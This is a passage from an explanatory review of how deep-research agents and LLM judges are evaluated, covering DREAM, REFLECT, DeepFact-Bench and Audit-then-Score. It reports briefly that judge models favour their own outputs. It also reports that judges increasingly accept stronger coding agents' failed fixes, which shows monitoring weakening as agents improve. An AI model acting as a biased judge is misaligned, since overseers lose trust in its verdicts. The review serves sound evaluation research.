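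Huang and colleagues, who built DRBench Pro, tested whether it matters which model writes the criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 had created the original benchmark, and Claude Opus 5 came first on it. The researchers had Kimi K2.6 create new tasks and criteria from the same starting topics, and compared four agents on ten cases:

| Agent | Average score, Claude's criteria | Average score, Kimi's criteria |
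|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.84 | 40.20 |
| Grok 4.5 | 51.25 | 37.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.65 | 34.21 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 44.09 | 25.84 |

Claude stayed in first place, but its lead over Grok shrank from 0.87 to 0.34 standard deviations, and its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol from 1.55 to 0.81. Kimi also wrote new research questions, so the criteria may not explain the whole change, and there were only ten cases. Still, the result is a reason to have more than one model write the criteria.

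A judge may also favour its own outputs when it applies the criteria. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this with criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. They counted how often each judge wrongly passed outputs that failed a criterion. On coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DREAM's default judge, wrongly passed its own outputs 1.78 times as often as those of unrelated models. On instructions such as "no commas", the ratio was 0.98, which is no sign of favouritism. A majority vote of judges from five model families generally reduced the bias but did not remove it.

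### Does retrieved evidence answer the objection?

DREAM, however, doesn't rely only on a model's opinion. The metrics that Deutsch and colleagues studied used only the source text and the output, whereas DREAM's agent searches the web before it writes the checklist. If the model's training data put Norvale's electric fleet at 120 buses but the search finds the agency's current figure of 210, DREAM's agent can put 210 on the checklist. The agent being evaluated then gets no credit for reporting the outdated 120.

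This reply covers whether each item on the list is true, but not how the items are chosen. An evaluator can check the agency's website to see how many buses Norvale has, but the website won't show whether a good report must discuss driver training. That choice still depends on the model and on what its searches happen to find.

Combining several lists should help. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of combining sources on RubricAtlas, their financial benchmark. Questions drawn from one expert report per type covered 51% of the full set on average, while three reports covered 79% and ten covered 96%. The rank correlation between how these questions and the full set ordered the agents rose from 0.69 to 0.79 and then 0.95. Part of the improvement comes from having more questions, since random sets of the same sizes also did better as they grew. DREAM could do the equivalent by having several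 different models research the query and combining their lists.

The objection is weaker for factual correctness. DREAM compares the report's claims with search results, so a report doesn't have to resemble any other text to score well. The objection is strongest for writing quality, where the judge looks nothing up and scores the report against a fixed description of good writing. Deutsch and colleagues accept that a reference isn't obviously useful for judging fluency, but they recommend using scores made without one to understand how a model behaves rather than to decide which model is best.

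### The writing-quality test

DREAM's writing score is the average of three scores out of 100, which a judge model gives for ideas and content, organisation, and sentence fluency. Some of the judge's detailed instructions are debatable. For instance, 40% of the organisation score depends on how logically the report groups its bullet points, which is an odd test for a report written in continuous prose.

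To check the score, Ben Avraham and colleagues used 300 existing reports, one from each of six agents on 50 queries. They ranked the agents by DREAM's writing score and by RACE, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of agents, C is the number of pairs both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Six agents make 15 pairs. If the rankings agree on 12 and disagree on three, tau is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree and disagree on equal numbers of pairs.

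The average tau was 0.6. The researchers call this a reliable signal because people's agreement on readability typically falls between 0.5 and 0.7, though they give no source for that range.

RACE is an automatic score that uses a reference report. The test therefore shows that DREAM can roughly reproduce RACE's rankings without one. It doesn't show that either method is right about which reports are well written. For that, the researchers rely on earlier evidence that RACE reflects human preferences. In Du and colleagues' study, RACE ordered 71.3% of pairs as the experts did. If DREAM agreed with RACE on 80% of those same pairs, its agreement with the experts could be anywhere from 51%, which is close to chance, to 91%. The 71.3% was also for RACE's overall score, not for readability alone. Asking people to rank some of the 300 reports would have been a more direct test.

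### Three agents and three judges

DREAM's average scores for the three open agents, over all 231 queries, were:

| Agent | Writing quality | Factual correctness | Coverage | Reasoning quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smolagents | 63.97 | 58.15 | 75.95 | 69.16 |
| LangChain | 62.17 | 44.64 | 65.96 | 57.28 |
| Tongyi | 61.72 | 55.09 | 57.95 | 45.48 |

Smolagents led on all four scores, though it rarely cited its sources. The agents differed by almost 24 points on reasoning but by no more than 2.3 on writing. Tongyi's agent came second for facts but last for coverage and reasoning, so a single combined score would have hidden a difference between it and LangChain's agent.

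The researchers then replaced the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 for the queries from DeepResearch Bench. Each cell below gives the scores from Claude, DeepSeek and Kimi, in that order:

| Agent | Writing quality | Factual correctness | Coverage | Reasoning quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smolagents | 63.30, 67.10, 64.43 | 57.64, 54.45, 58.76 | 74.15, 73.57, 69.74 | 63.68, 71.89, 63.00 |
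| LangChain | 63.69, 66.19, 61.90 | 46.02, 47.35, 48.96 | 64.99, 63.86, 60.53 | 53.34, 67.68, 57.50 |
| Tongyi | 63.95, 65.27, 58.82 | 58.58, 57.46, 61.55 | 58.53, 57.00, 51.01 | 40.56, 56.20, 43.27 |

The order of the agents stayed the same on facts, coverage, reasoning and the two metrics for citations and sources. On writing quality, DeepSeek and Kimi exactly reversed Claude's order. Ben Avraham and colleagues call this a slight exception, because Claude's three scores were so close together. The explanation is fair, but it also means the default judge's scores barely separated these agents on writing.

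Three agents can be ranked in only six ways. If the three judges had ranked them at random, all three would have agreed on a given metric one time in 36, so their agreement on five metrics is unlikely to be luck. The test was fairly easy, though, because most of the gaps between agents were large. With Claude as judge, each agent's coverage score was at least six points from the next.

Wang and colleagues ran a harder test on RubricAtlas, with ten agents and two judges. One judge scored the agents 8 points lower on average than the other. The judges agreed on the order of all 28 pairs of agents that the higher-scoring judge had placed more than two points apart, but disagreed on the order of several agents in the middle of the table, where five were within 1.5 points of each other. DREAM's rankings may be similarly stable for agents whose scores are far apart and uncertain for those whose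 scores are close.

Scores can also change greatly between judges while the ranking stays the same. Smolagents scored 9.44 for the authority of its sources when Claude was the judge and 60.72 when DeepSeek was. It stayed in second place because LangChain's agent scored about 85 and Tongyi's never scored more than 6.22. On reasoning, Smolagents led LangChain's agent by 10.3 points with Claude but only 4.2 with DeepSeek. An agent's score therefore means little without the name of the judge.

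The swap did not test for a hidden reference either, because it changed only the scoring model. The checklists and probes still came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Repeating the experiment with checklists from DeepSeek and Kimi would show whether Smolagents keeps its lead when the criteria for a report's content come from another company's model.

### Do longer reports get higher coverage scores?

Smolagents' reports were also the longest. On all three benchmarks, the order of the agents by coverage was the same as their order by length:

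| Benchmark | Smolagents | LangChain | Tongyi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 3,092 words, 74.15 | 1,628 words, 64.99 | 1,431 words, 58.53 |
| LiveResearchBench | 3,009 words, 73.55 | 1,792 words, 63.66 | 1,505 words, 55.17 |
| ResearchRubrics | 3,735 words, 78.74 | 1,763 words, 68.25 | 1,436 words, 59.87 |

This is to be expected from a score with no penalty for extra text, since an agent that isn't sure which facts matter can include them all. But length can't explain all of the differences in score. LangChain's reports were only 14 to 23% longer than Tongyi's, yet they scored 6.5 to 8.5 points higher on coverage. Smolagents' reports were about twice as long as LangChain's and scored about 10 points higher.

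In RubricAtlas, scores rose by roughly four to six points for each doubling of length, depending on the judge. If the same rate applied to DREAM, length would account for about half of Smolagents' lead over LangChain's agent. This estimate is rough because the two benchmarks use different questions. A longer report may also score higher because its author did more research. The padding test on RubricAtlas found no detectable gain, but it was too small to rule out gains of up to about three points. It also used only irrelevant or repeated text, whereas the most likely kind of padding is on topic but adds no information.

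Huang and colleagues tested length more directly by asking seven models to repeat 24 tasks with a target of 1,200 words. Qwen3.8 Max cut its reports from 2,252 words to 1,198, and its coverage fell from 49.11% to 43.31%. Gemma 4 31B lengthened its reports from 643 words to 1,035, and its coverage rose from 32.09% to 34.01%. The top three models stayed the same but changed order, so length affected the scores without determining them. In the benchmark's main results, Grok 4.5 came second with an average of 1,732 words, ahead of Perplexity's deep research agent, which wrote 8,987.

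Han and colleagues found little association between length and report quality across 800 reports in DEER. Their quality score covers several aspects of a report, whereas DREAM's coverage score only counts facts, so extra text is more likely to raise DREAM's score.

Whether a longer report deserves its extra points depends on the reader. The official in Norvale may want every relevant fact, or may have only ten minutes to read before a meeting. Ben Avraham and colleagues publish the reports' lengths but don't adjust the scores for them. They could ask every agent for a report of about 1,500 words and publish those scores beside the originals.

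### Repeating an evaluation on a changing web

Changes to the web make an evaluation hard to repeat and progress hard to measure. *ScholarGym* (2026), a benchmark for the search stage of deep research, calls this problem a "reproducibility gap". Ben Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that DREAM depends on outside search services and describe this as a tradeoff for checking current facts.

*WebHarbor* (2026) reports that in one benchmark for agents that operate websites, changes to the sites had made 22% of the tasks outdated, and that in another, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks. An evaluator of reports only has to read pages, so it may well fail less often, but it faces the same obstacles. Jin and colleagues left the citation check FACT out of their benchmark because so many cited pages disappear over time.

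How closely someone can repeat an evaluation depends on what the evaluator saved. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a benchmark for long web searches, distinguishes three ways to do it:

- Recalculate the scores from the saved verdicts. This should give the same result, but it can't reveal a wrong verdict.
- Run the judge again on the saved material. The results may differ because the provider has updated the model or because its answers vary from run to run.
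- Visit the live pages again. They may have changed, moved or disappeared, so this produces new evidence.

Judges alone add some variation to scores. Wang and colleagues had a judge rescore 100 RubricAtlas reports under slightly different instructions. They estimated a standard deviation of 4.1 points for a single report and 0.42 points for an agent's average over 98 tasks. Averaging doesn't reduce the effect of changes to the web in the same way, because one change can affect every agent's score on a question.

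One solution is to have agents search a dated copy of the web, or of part of it. In one part of DRBench Pro, seven models use the same tools to search a copy of the English Wikipedia from 1 July 2026. Anyone can run a new model on the same pages a year later, and changes in the pages can't explain a difference in scores. But such a test can't show whether an agent finds this week's news, and Norvale's fleet list is unlikely to be in Wikipedia. Such a test also leaves out commercial agents that use their own search engines.

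Another solution is to let agents search the live web and to save what the evaluator used: the date, the checklist, the search results and the text of each page. If someone later disputes that Norvale had 210 electric buses in December 2026, the saved fleet list can show whether it did, even if the agency has since replaced the list.

The saved checklist would also work for other reports written for the same date. The saved pages would be less useful for checking facts, because every report makes different claims. For example, if a new report mentions a fire at a Norvale depot, an evaluator that never searched for fires would have to go back to the live web.

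A saved checklist goes out of date, so an evaluator who used one to compare agents from 2026 and 2027 would have to hide newer pages from the later agent, as Ben Avraham and colleagues did when they produced outdated reports. This is possible with open-source agents but difficult with commercial ones.

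## How reliable the evaluators are

Meta-evaluation measures how often evaluators make mistakes. Researchers mainly do this in two ways. They plant an error in a report, for instance by changing Norvale's 210 electric buses to 310, and check whether the evaluator notices, or they have people judge the same reports as the evaluator and count how often the two agree.

When researchers plant an error in a report, they can tell whether the evaluator missed it. But the result depends on which errors they plant and how well they hide them, and it doesn't show how often real reports contain such errors. Researchers can also compare the evaluator's judgments with people's, using unaltered reports that contain the mistakes agents really make. However, people may overlook the same errors as the evaluator, or disagree with one another because they want different things from a report.

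The task given to human raters also matters. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset about agents that write code or serve customers, people rated criticisms made by judge models. Such ratings can show how many of the criticisms are sound, but not how many errors the judges missed.

### One planted fault at a time

In May 2026, *Time to REFLECT* introduced REFLECT, a benchmark of 472 pairs of texts. Each pair consists of an original and a copy with one planted fault. In 272 pairs, the text is the record of an agent's run, including its reasoning, its searches and what they returned. Of these, 140 have a reasoning fault, such as repeating a search without building on earlier results, and 132 have a tool-use fault, such as a search that drops one of the user's conditions. The other 200 pairs are final reports with faults such as an invented fact, a citation that doesn't support its claim or a missing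 topic.

A model made each faulty copy by changing only one step or passage of the original. Two people with graduate-level expertise then confirmed that the copy contained the intended fault, that the original did not, and that the edit had caused no other major problem. Any other mistakes in the original are also in the copy. This makes the comparison better controlled than DREAM's planted-flaw test, which used separately written reports.

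The judge scores each text without seeing the other. It gets a pair right only if

S(original) > S(faulty copy)

where S is the judge's score. If it gives both texts a 4, it has missed the fault. This table shows the results for six of the 14 judges, which scored whole runs or reports with a rubric:

| Judge | Reasoning faults | Tool-use faults | Report faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
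| GPT-5.3-codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

The best results were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports. Ties count as wrong answers, so the 47.5% can't be compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. For example, a judge might score the original higher in 95 of the 200 report pairs, give equal scores in 95 and prefer the faulty copy in ten. Its accuracy would be 47.5%, but when it gave the two reports different scores, it would be right about nine times out of ten. Qwen3-32B's 0.0% for reasoning almost certainly means that it gave equal scores nearly every time, since a judge that guessed would have got some of the 140 pairs right.

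The accuracy expected from random scoring depends on how often scores tie. A judge that picked whole numbers from 1 to 5 at random would tie in 20% of pairs and get 40% right. On a finer scale with hardly any ties, it would get about 50% right, which is more than any of the judges got on reports. Accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish a careful judge that misses small faults from an erratic one. Publishing the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the faulty copy would solve this.

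Detection also varied with the kind of fault. GPT-5.4 caught 10 of the 11 cases in which an agent had chosen the wrong tool. The best judge caught 51.8% of the 83 pairs in which a final report had an invented fact, a bad citation or a conclusion without enough evidence. The best result for incoherent reports was 65.5%.

The published prompts give the judge a text to score and no search tools. When the text is the record of a run, the judge can compare the agent's claims with the search results. When it is a final report that cites the wrong page for Norvale's bus count, the judge has nothing to check the number against, so some of the misses can be expected. Missing tools can't explain why judges overlooked incoherence, which is visible in the text. The judges all date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

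### Smaller pieces, rubrics and bigger choices

Judges did much better when they scored a single step or passage instead of the whole text. The effect of a rubric depended on what they were judging:

| Judge and type of fault | Whole text, no rubric | Whole text, rubric | Small piece, no rubric | Small piece, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reports | 14.5% | 39.5% | 37.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4, reports | 32.0% | 38.0% | 34.8% | 55.3% |
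| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports | 12.5% | 32.5% | 23.2% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 22.9% | 37.1% | 56.4% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 25.0% | 24.1% | 55.7% | 55.4% |

A single wrong number may barely affect a judge's overall impression of a 5,000-word report, but it is harder to overlook in one paragraph. The test was easier than evaluation in practice, though, because the researchers gave the judge the exact passage they had altered. In a new report, the location of any errors is unknown, so an evaluator would have to score every passage, which takes more work and creates more opportunities for false alarms.

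Some faults are also harder to see when reading only part of a report. A paragraph on Norvale's diesel suppliers may look fine by itself, and only someone who reads the whole report will notice that it has drifted from the question. Judges detected this kind of drift better when they had the full text.

Rubrics helped every judge evaluate reports. For evaluating reasoning, they helped GPT-5.4 when it read the whole run but lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on single steps from 34.3% to 21.4%. The researchers' explanation is that a rubric turns one decision into several, and a weak judge can't make them all reliably over a long record.

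Developers also use judges to pick the best of several attempts by an agent. To test this, the researchers had judges score an original alongside four to seven faulty copies, and counted a success only if the original scored highest. Accuracy was lower than on pairs, especially for runs, partly because the original had to outscore every copy. If a judge had an independent 50% chance of scoring the original above each of five faulty copies, it would put the original first about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Real judgments are not independent, so the drop is smaller, but a judge that performs acceptably on pairs can still be poor at picking the best of several attempts.

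### PhD-level specialists as fact-checkers

Huang and colleagues, who built the checker DeepFact-Eval, tested human checkers with planted errors. They recruited PhD-level specialists who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. Each specialist wrote six research questions, received reports from deep research systems and chose the three they felt most confident checking. The specialists then labelled about 40 important or risky claims per report as supported, inconclusive or contradictory.

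About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests. Most contained an error that the researchers had planted, and the rest were narrow claims that they had confirmed against the cited source. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

Working alone, the specialists correctly labelled only 87 of the 143 hidden claims (60.8%). Of the 143 claims, 120 had planted errors, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. The other 23 claims were true, so even if the specialists wrongly rejected all of them, at least 33 of their 56 mistakes were planted errors they accepted.

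This shows that people with relevant expertise often accept a plausible false sentence. If a benchmark takes its correct answers from one round of expert labels, a checker may lose points for being right. Specialists don't necessarily get 40% of all claims wrong, because ordinary reports contain a smaller share of errors. Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the test claims were unsupported according to the final labels, and the researchers had deliberately sampled risky claims.

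### Audit-then-Score

Huang and colleagues responded with a procedure called Audit-then-Score, in which the labels can change:

1. Experts label the claims, which gives the first version of the benchmark.
2. A new agent, the challenger, checks the claims and reaches its own verdicts.
3. Where a verdict differs from the current label, the challenger submits its evidence and reasoning.
4. An auditor compares them with the reasons for the current label and changes the label if the challenger's case is stronger. The auditor can be an expert or another agent.
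5. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark. The challenger's score is the share of its verdicts that match this version.

Suppose an expert relied on the fleet list from January 2025 and labelled "Norvale runs 120 electric buses" as supported. A challenger finds the agency's current list, which gives 210, and proposes changing the label to "contradictory". If the auditor agrees, the label changes before anyone calculates the challenger's score, so the challenger doesn't lose a point for the correction, as it would under a fixed answer key.

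In the study, the same specialists audited three agents in turn, all of which could search. The first was a general research agent running on GPT-4.1, and the other two were versions of DeepFact-Eval running on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The accuracy of the labels on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then to 85.3% and 90.9%.

The gain might have come with new errors if the specialists had simply believed whatever the agents wrote. Huang and colleagues published a breakdown whose totals match the first audit round. On 23 hidden claims, the specialist was right at first and the agent was wrong. The specialist kept the right answer on 19 of them and switched to the agent's wrong answer on four, or 2.8% of all hidden claims. On 40 other claims, the agent was right and the specialist was wrong at first, and the specialist accepted the correction on 32.

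On another 16 claims, the expert and the challenger were both wrong, and none of the labels improved. The procedure misses these errors because it sends only disagreements to the auditor. If the expert and every challenger rely on the same magazine article about Norvale's buses, for example, nobody will review the label.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the agents' evidence, because the specialists returned to the same reports over several rounds and became more familiar with them. A comparison group that reviewed the reports again without an agent would have helped separate the two effects.

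The expert work is manageable once the first version of DeepFact-Bench exists. Building the whole benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work, and the first round accounted for about two-thirds of the effort on the test claims. The number of claims that needed an expert fell from 621 in that round to 182 in the last. Reviewing a random 75% of the disagreements in each round would have given a final accuracy of 89.5%, close to the 90.9% from reviewing all of them.

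Huang and colleagues also let agents act as auditors. In every combination, the audited labels were more accurate than the audited agent's own verdicts. It made little difference whether the stronger agent was the auditor or the challenger, probably because an auditor can only choose between the cases it is given. Improving the labels further requires finding new evidence.

When agents both challenge and audit the labels, the labels could drift towards the agents' own habits. For example, if the challenger and auditor both prefer journal articles to government data, their changes could gradually build that preference into the labels, and later agents would score well for sharing it. The researchers acknowledge this risk and plan to call experts back whenever the accumulated changes exceed 5% of the labels, or about 47 of the benchmark's 944 claims. They also plan to keep testing the labels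 on hidden claims. They have not yet shown that these measures are enough to prevent drift.

### Agreement with what experts prefer

Audit-then-Score deals with claims that are true or false, but there may be no label to correct when the question is which of two reports is better. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examines how well expert preferences work as a test of a judge. Its evaluator, ScholarQA-CS2, scores reports on computer science questions by averaging four measures: how much of the expected content a report covers, how much of the text is relevant, how many claims are fully supported by their citations, and how many citations support their claims. The judge model reads the report and excerpts from its sources but doesn't search.

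Five experts read reports from six systems, three at a time, and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set of three took 45 to 50 minutes. The medals covered 200 questions and 600 pairs of reports, and two experts judged every pair.

The evaluator matched the experts' preference in 51.6% of cases, close to the 55.0% in which the experts matched each other, but that level of agreement is low. Random guessing among the three possible answers (one report, the other or a tie) would match about a third of the time. On the pairs where both experts agreed, the evaluator matched them 62.4% of the time.

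The paper also gives a more lenient figure for the experts, 82.9%, which is supposed to count half a point when only one of them called a tie. Even half a point for every disagreement would raise 55.0% to only 77.5%, so the two figures can't come from the same calculation.

The evaluator agreed with the experts somewhat more when Hwang and colleagues ranked the six systems by their average results than when they ranked the reports on a single question. The correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.40 for the systems and 0.25 for the reports. Leaving out Elicit, one of the six systems, raised the correlation between the system rankings to 0.70. The experts liked Elicit's reports less than the evaluator did, possibly because the researchers had reformatted them. Because one system changes the correlation this much, the correlation is weak evidence that a leaderboard can be trusted.

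Overall preferences are also a poor test of whether each measure works. In a smaller study of 60 pairs, the evaluator's coverage score matched the experts' overall preference only 25.0% of the time, but it matched their ratings of coverage 58.3% of the time. Experts care about more than coverage, so the lower figure doesn't show that the coverage score is useless. They also differed in what they cared about. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to support from citations.

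Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge is more like a researcher with general knowledge of a field than a specialist. It agreed with experts on 65.0% of pairs when the experts chose questions near their own field, but on 57.3% when they wrote the questions. These percentages come from 60 and 75 pairs, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The researchers also had to replace one of the systems between the two studies.

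Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. When Hwang and colleagues compared only three systems of clearly different quality, both the experts and the evaluator agreed more often. This is one reason not to compare their 51.6% directly with the 71.3% Du and colleagues reported for RACE, a figure based on four agents and different rules.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two reports that the judge, Qwen3-Max, scored much higher than people did. The first responded to a question about "Streamable HTTP", a new feature from the AI company Anthropic, but most of its roughly 14,000 tokens (words or parts of words) covered an older streaming feature. The judge confused the two features and gave the report 8.85 out of 10, while the human score was 5.37. The second responded to a chemist who had asked how to simulate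 an electric field when a molecule's orientation is uncertain. It covered plenty of background but spent only a few sentences on the orientation. The judge gave it 9.26, while people gave it 5.87.

A search might have cleared up the confusion over the two features, but it would have helped less with the chemistry report, where the judge needed to notice that most of the text didn't answer the question. Chen and colleagues tested only judges without search. Rubrics raised these judges' average agreement with people from 55% to 71% on the Chinese reports from DeepResearch Bench, but only from 42% to 48% on the researchers' own set of 640 Chinese and English reports. A judge that passes a test on one set of reports can therefore do much worse on another.

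### Stronger agents make more convincing mistakes

A judge can also become less reliable without changing, because the agents it judges improve. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, September 2026) compared the verdicts of three judge models on 35 versions of a coding agent. Each version had tried to fix the same 250 software problems. The judges saw each problem and the proposed fix but could not run the code. Automated tests had already determined whether each fix worked.

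The judges accepted many fixes that had failed the tests. For the median agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40.0% of the failed fixes, Gemini 3.5 Flash 65.7% and GPT-5 mini 66.0%. On the same problems, the judges accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. The correlation between an agent's success rate and the rate at which the judges accepted its failed fixes averaged 0.82. Li found the same pattern in eight versions of another coding agent.

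Better agents presumably make subtler mistakes, though the study doesn't establish the cause. To test whether agents' confident summaries of their own work might be the cause, Li added them to some of the prompts, but the judges did not accept measurably more failed fixes. The tests aren't perfect either. Another model disputed the test results for 23.4% of a sample of failures that most judges had accepted, but it did not dispute them more often for stronger agents.

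A judge's error rates can change when the agent it checks changes, so measuring them once may not be enough to correct for them. Suppose a judge checks the claims in reports by an old version of a research agent, and 55% of those claims are true. The judge accepts 90% of the true claims and 50% of the false ones, which is 72% of all claims. In the new version's reports, 60% of the claims are true, but the false ones are more convincing. The judge still accepts 90% of the true claims but now accepts 60% of the false ones, so its overall acceptance rate rises to 78%.

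The raw scores suggest an improvement of six points, close to the true five. The standard correction uses the error rates from the old version:

corrected share = (share accepted − share of false claims accepted) / (share of true claims accepted − share of false claims accepted)

For the new version, this gives (0.78 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50), or 0.70. The agent now appears to have improved by 15 points instead of five. The correction counts the extra acceptance of false claims as better work, and dividing by 0.40 magnifies the mistake. In Li's comparisons of old and new coding agents, corrections of this kind raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

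Even a strong judge can rank two agents in the wrong order. In a test with customer-service agents, GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on shopping tasks, although GPT-4o's official score was 9 points lower. The judge marked Claude down because it often broke a rule against using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. The official score depended only on whether the task succeeded.

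Nobody has yet repeated this study with research reports, and its coding judges had no tools. A judge that looks up Norvale's bus count may be less vulnerable to a convincing false number than one that has to guess whether the number is plausible. Still, the results suggest that fixed test sets can become misleading. REFLECT and DeepFact-Bench can show how well a judge handles reports from the agents of 2025 and 2026. If next year's agents make subtler errors, the judge's verdicts on new reports may get worse without any change in its score on the old test. Li recommends checking a sample of current outputs from both versions instead.

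### Do agentic judges do better?

In November 2026, You and colleagues compared five agentic judges with three judges that reason at length but have no tools or helpers. The comparison used three established benchmarks. Each gives the judge two answers to a question, and the judge has to pick the better one. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Judge | Agentic | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
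|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Yes | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Yes | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Yes | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | Yes | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Yes | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM | No | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RRM | No | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 | No | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

TIR-Judge did best on two of the benchmarks, but the other four agentic judges scored below all three non-agentic ones on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The judges run on different small models with different training, and You and colleagues combined published scores with their own reproductions. The table therefore can't show how removing a judge's tools would affect its performance.

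The word "agentic" also covers very different designs here. TIR-Judge works partly by running code, which suits questions about maths and programming. Multi-Agent Verification adds up the verdicts of several checkers, each of which looks at one aspect of an answer. Neither method would find Norvale's fleet list. The benchmarks mostly cover conversation, safety, reasoning, maths and code, where a search often has little to find, and You and colleagues note that these benchmarks only partly test an evaluator's ability to seek evidence.

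Of the studies described here that involve research reports, only the one by Huang and colleagues tested evaluators with search tools, and it tested them on single claims, not on coverage, argument or overall quality. The low detection rates in REFLECT and the modest agreement in the study by Hwang and colleagues come from static judges. These results are good reasons to distrust static judges, but they don't show whether an agentic evaluator would do better or fail in the same way.

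DREAM came out before REFLECT and DeepFact-Bench. Researchers could now test its fact-checking step on DeepFact-Bench's claims, which are harder than the famous myths in DREAM's own test. They could also measure what search adds by having the same judge score REFLECT's report pairs with and without search, especially the 29 pairs with invented facts and the 26 with bad citations.
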